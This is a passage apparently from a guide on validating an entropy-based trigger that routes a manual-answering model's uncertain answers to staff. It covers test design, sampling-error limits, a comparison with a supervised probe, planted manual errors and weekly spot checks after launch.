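| Does length set it off? | 300 questions that had correct answers, asked again with an irrelevant paragraph | At most 10 correct answers newly interrupted |
| Is entropy better than a simple rule? | A random trigger, and one that fires on the longest answers, each firing as often as the entropy trigger | At least 25 more wrong answers caught than by either |
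| Does the intervention help? | A four-week trial in which a coin flip decides whether to pass the question to staff | Fewer repairs based on wrong answers, and no long delays for correct ones |

The limits leave room for sampling error. If the true false positive rate were 3%, the chance of seeing 120 or fewer interruptions would be only about 2%. Similarly, meeting the limit of 10 in 300 shows that the rate in each special group is below 6%. A random trigger that fired on 4% of answers would catch about 8 of the 200 wrong ones, a tenth of the required 80.

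The company also trains a supervised probe on the first 1,000 marked answers. If the probe catches many more errors than the label-free signal at the same false positive rate, the company should use the probe, because it already has the labels. The company leaves questions about brakes out of the coin-flip trial, and staff check all of those answers.

Planted errors show which failures the trigger is likely to miss. In 100 cases, the company removes the page that contains the answer. In another 100, it changes a number in the manual. The model may well be uncertain when the page is missing, but it will probably copy the changed number confidently, with low entropy. The company reports the two detection rates separately and sets no minimum for either. If the second rate is near zero, the company needs another way to find mistakes in its manuals.

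Each week after launch, staff check 300 random answers on which the trigger did not fire. If the trigger still catches 80 of every 200 wrong answers, about 2.5% of the answers it lets through will be wrong, or seven or eight in the sample. The company investigates if the sample contains 14 or more wrong answers, which would happen by chance about once a year. It also investigates any sudden change in how often the trigger fires. When the model or the manuals change substantially, the company sets a new threshold and repeats the final test with new answers.
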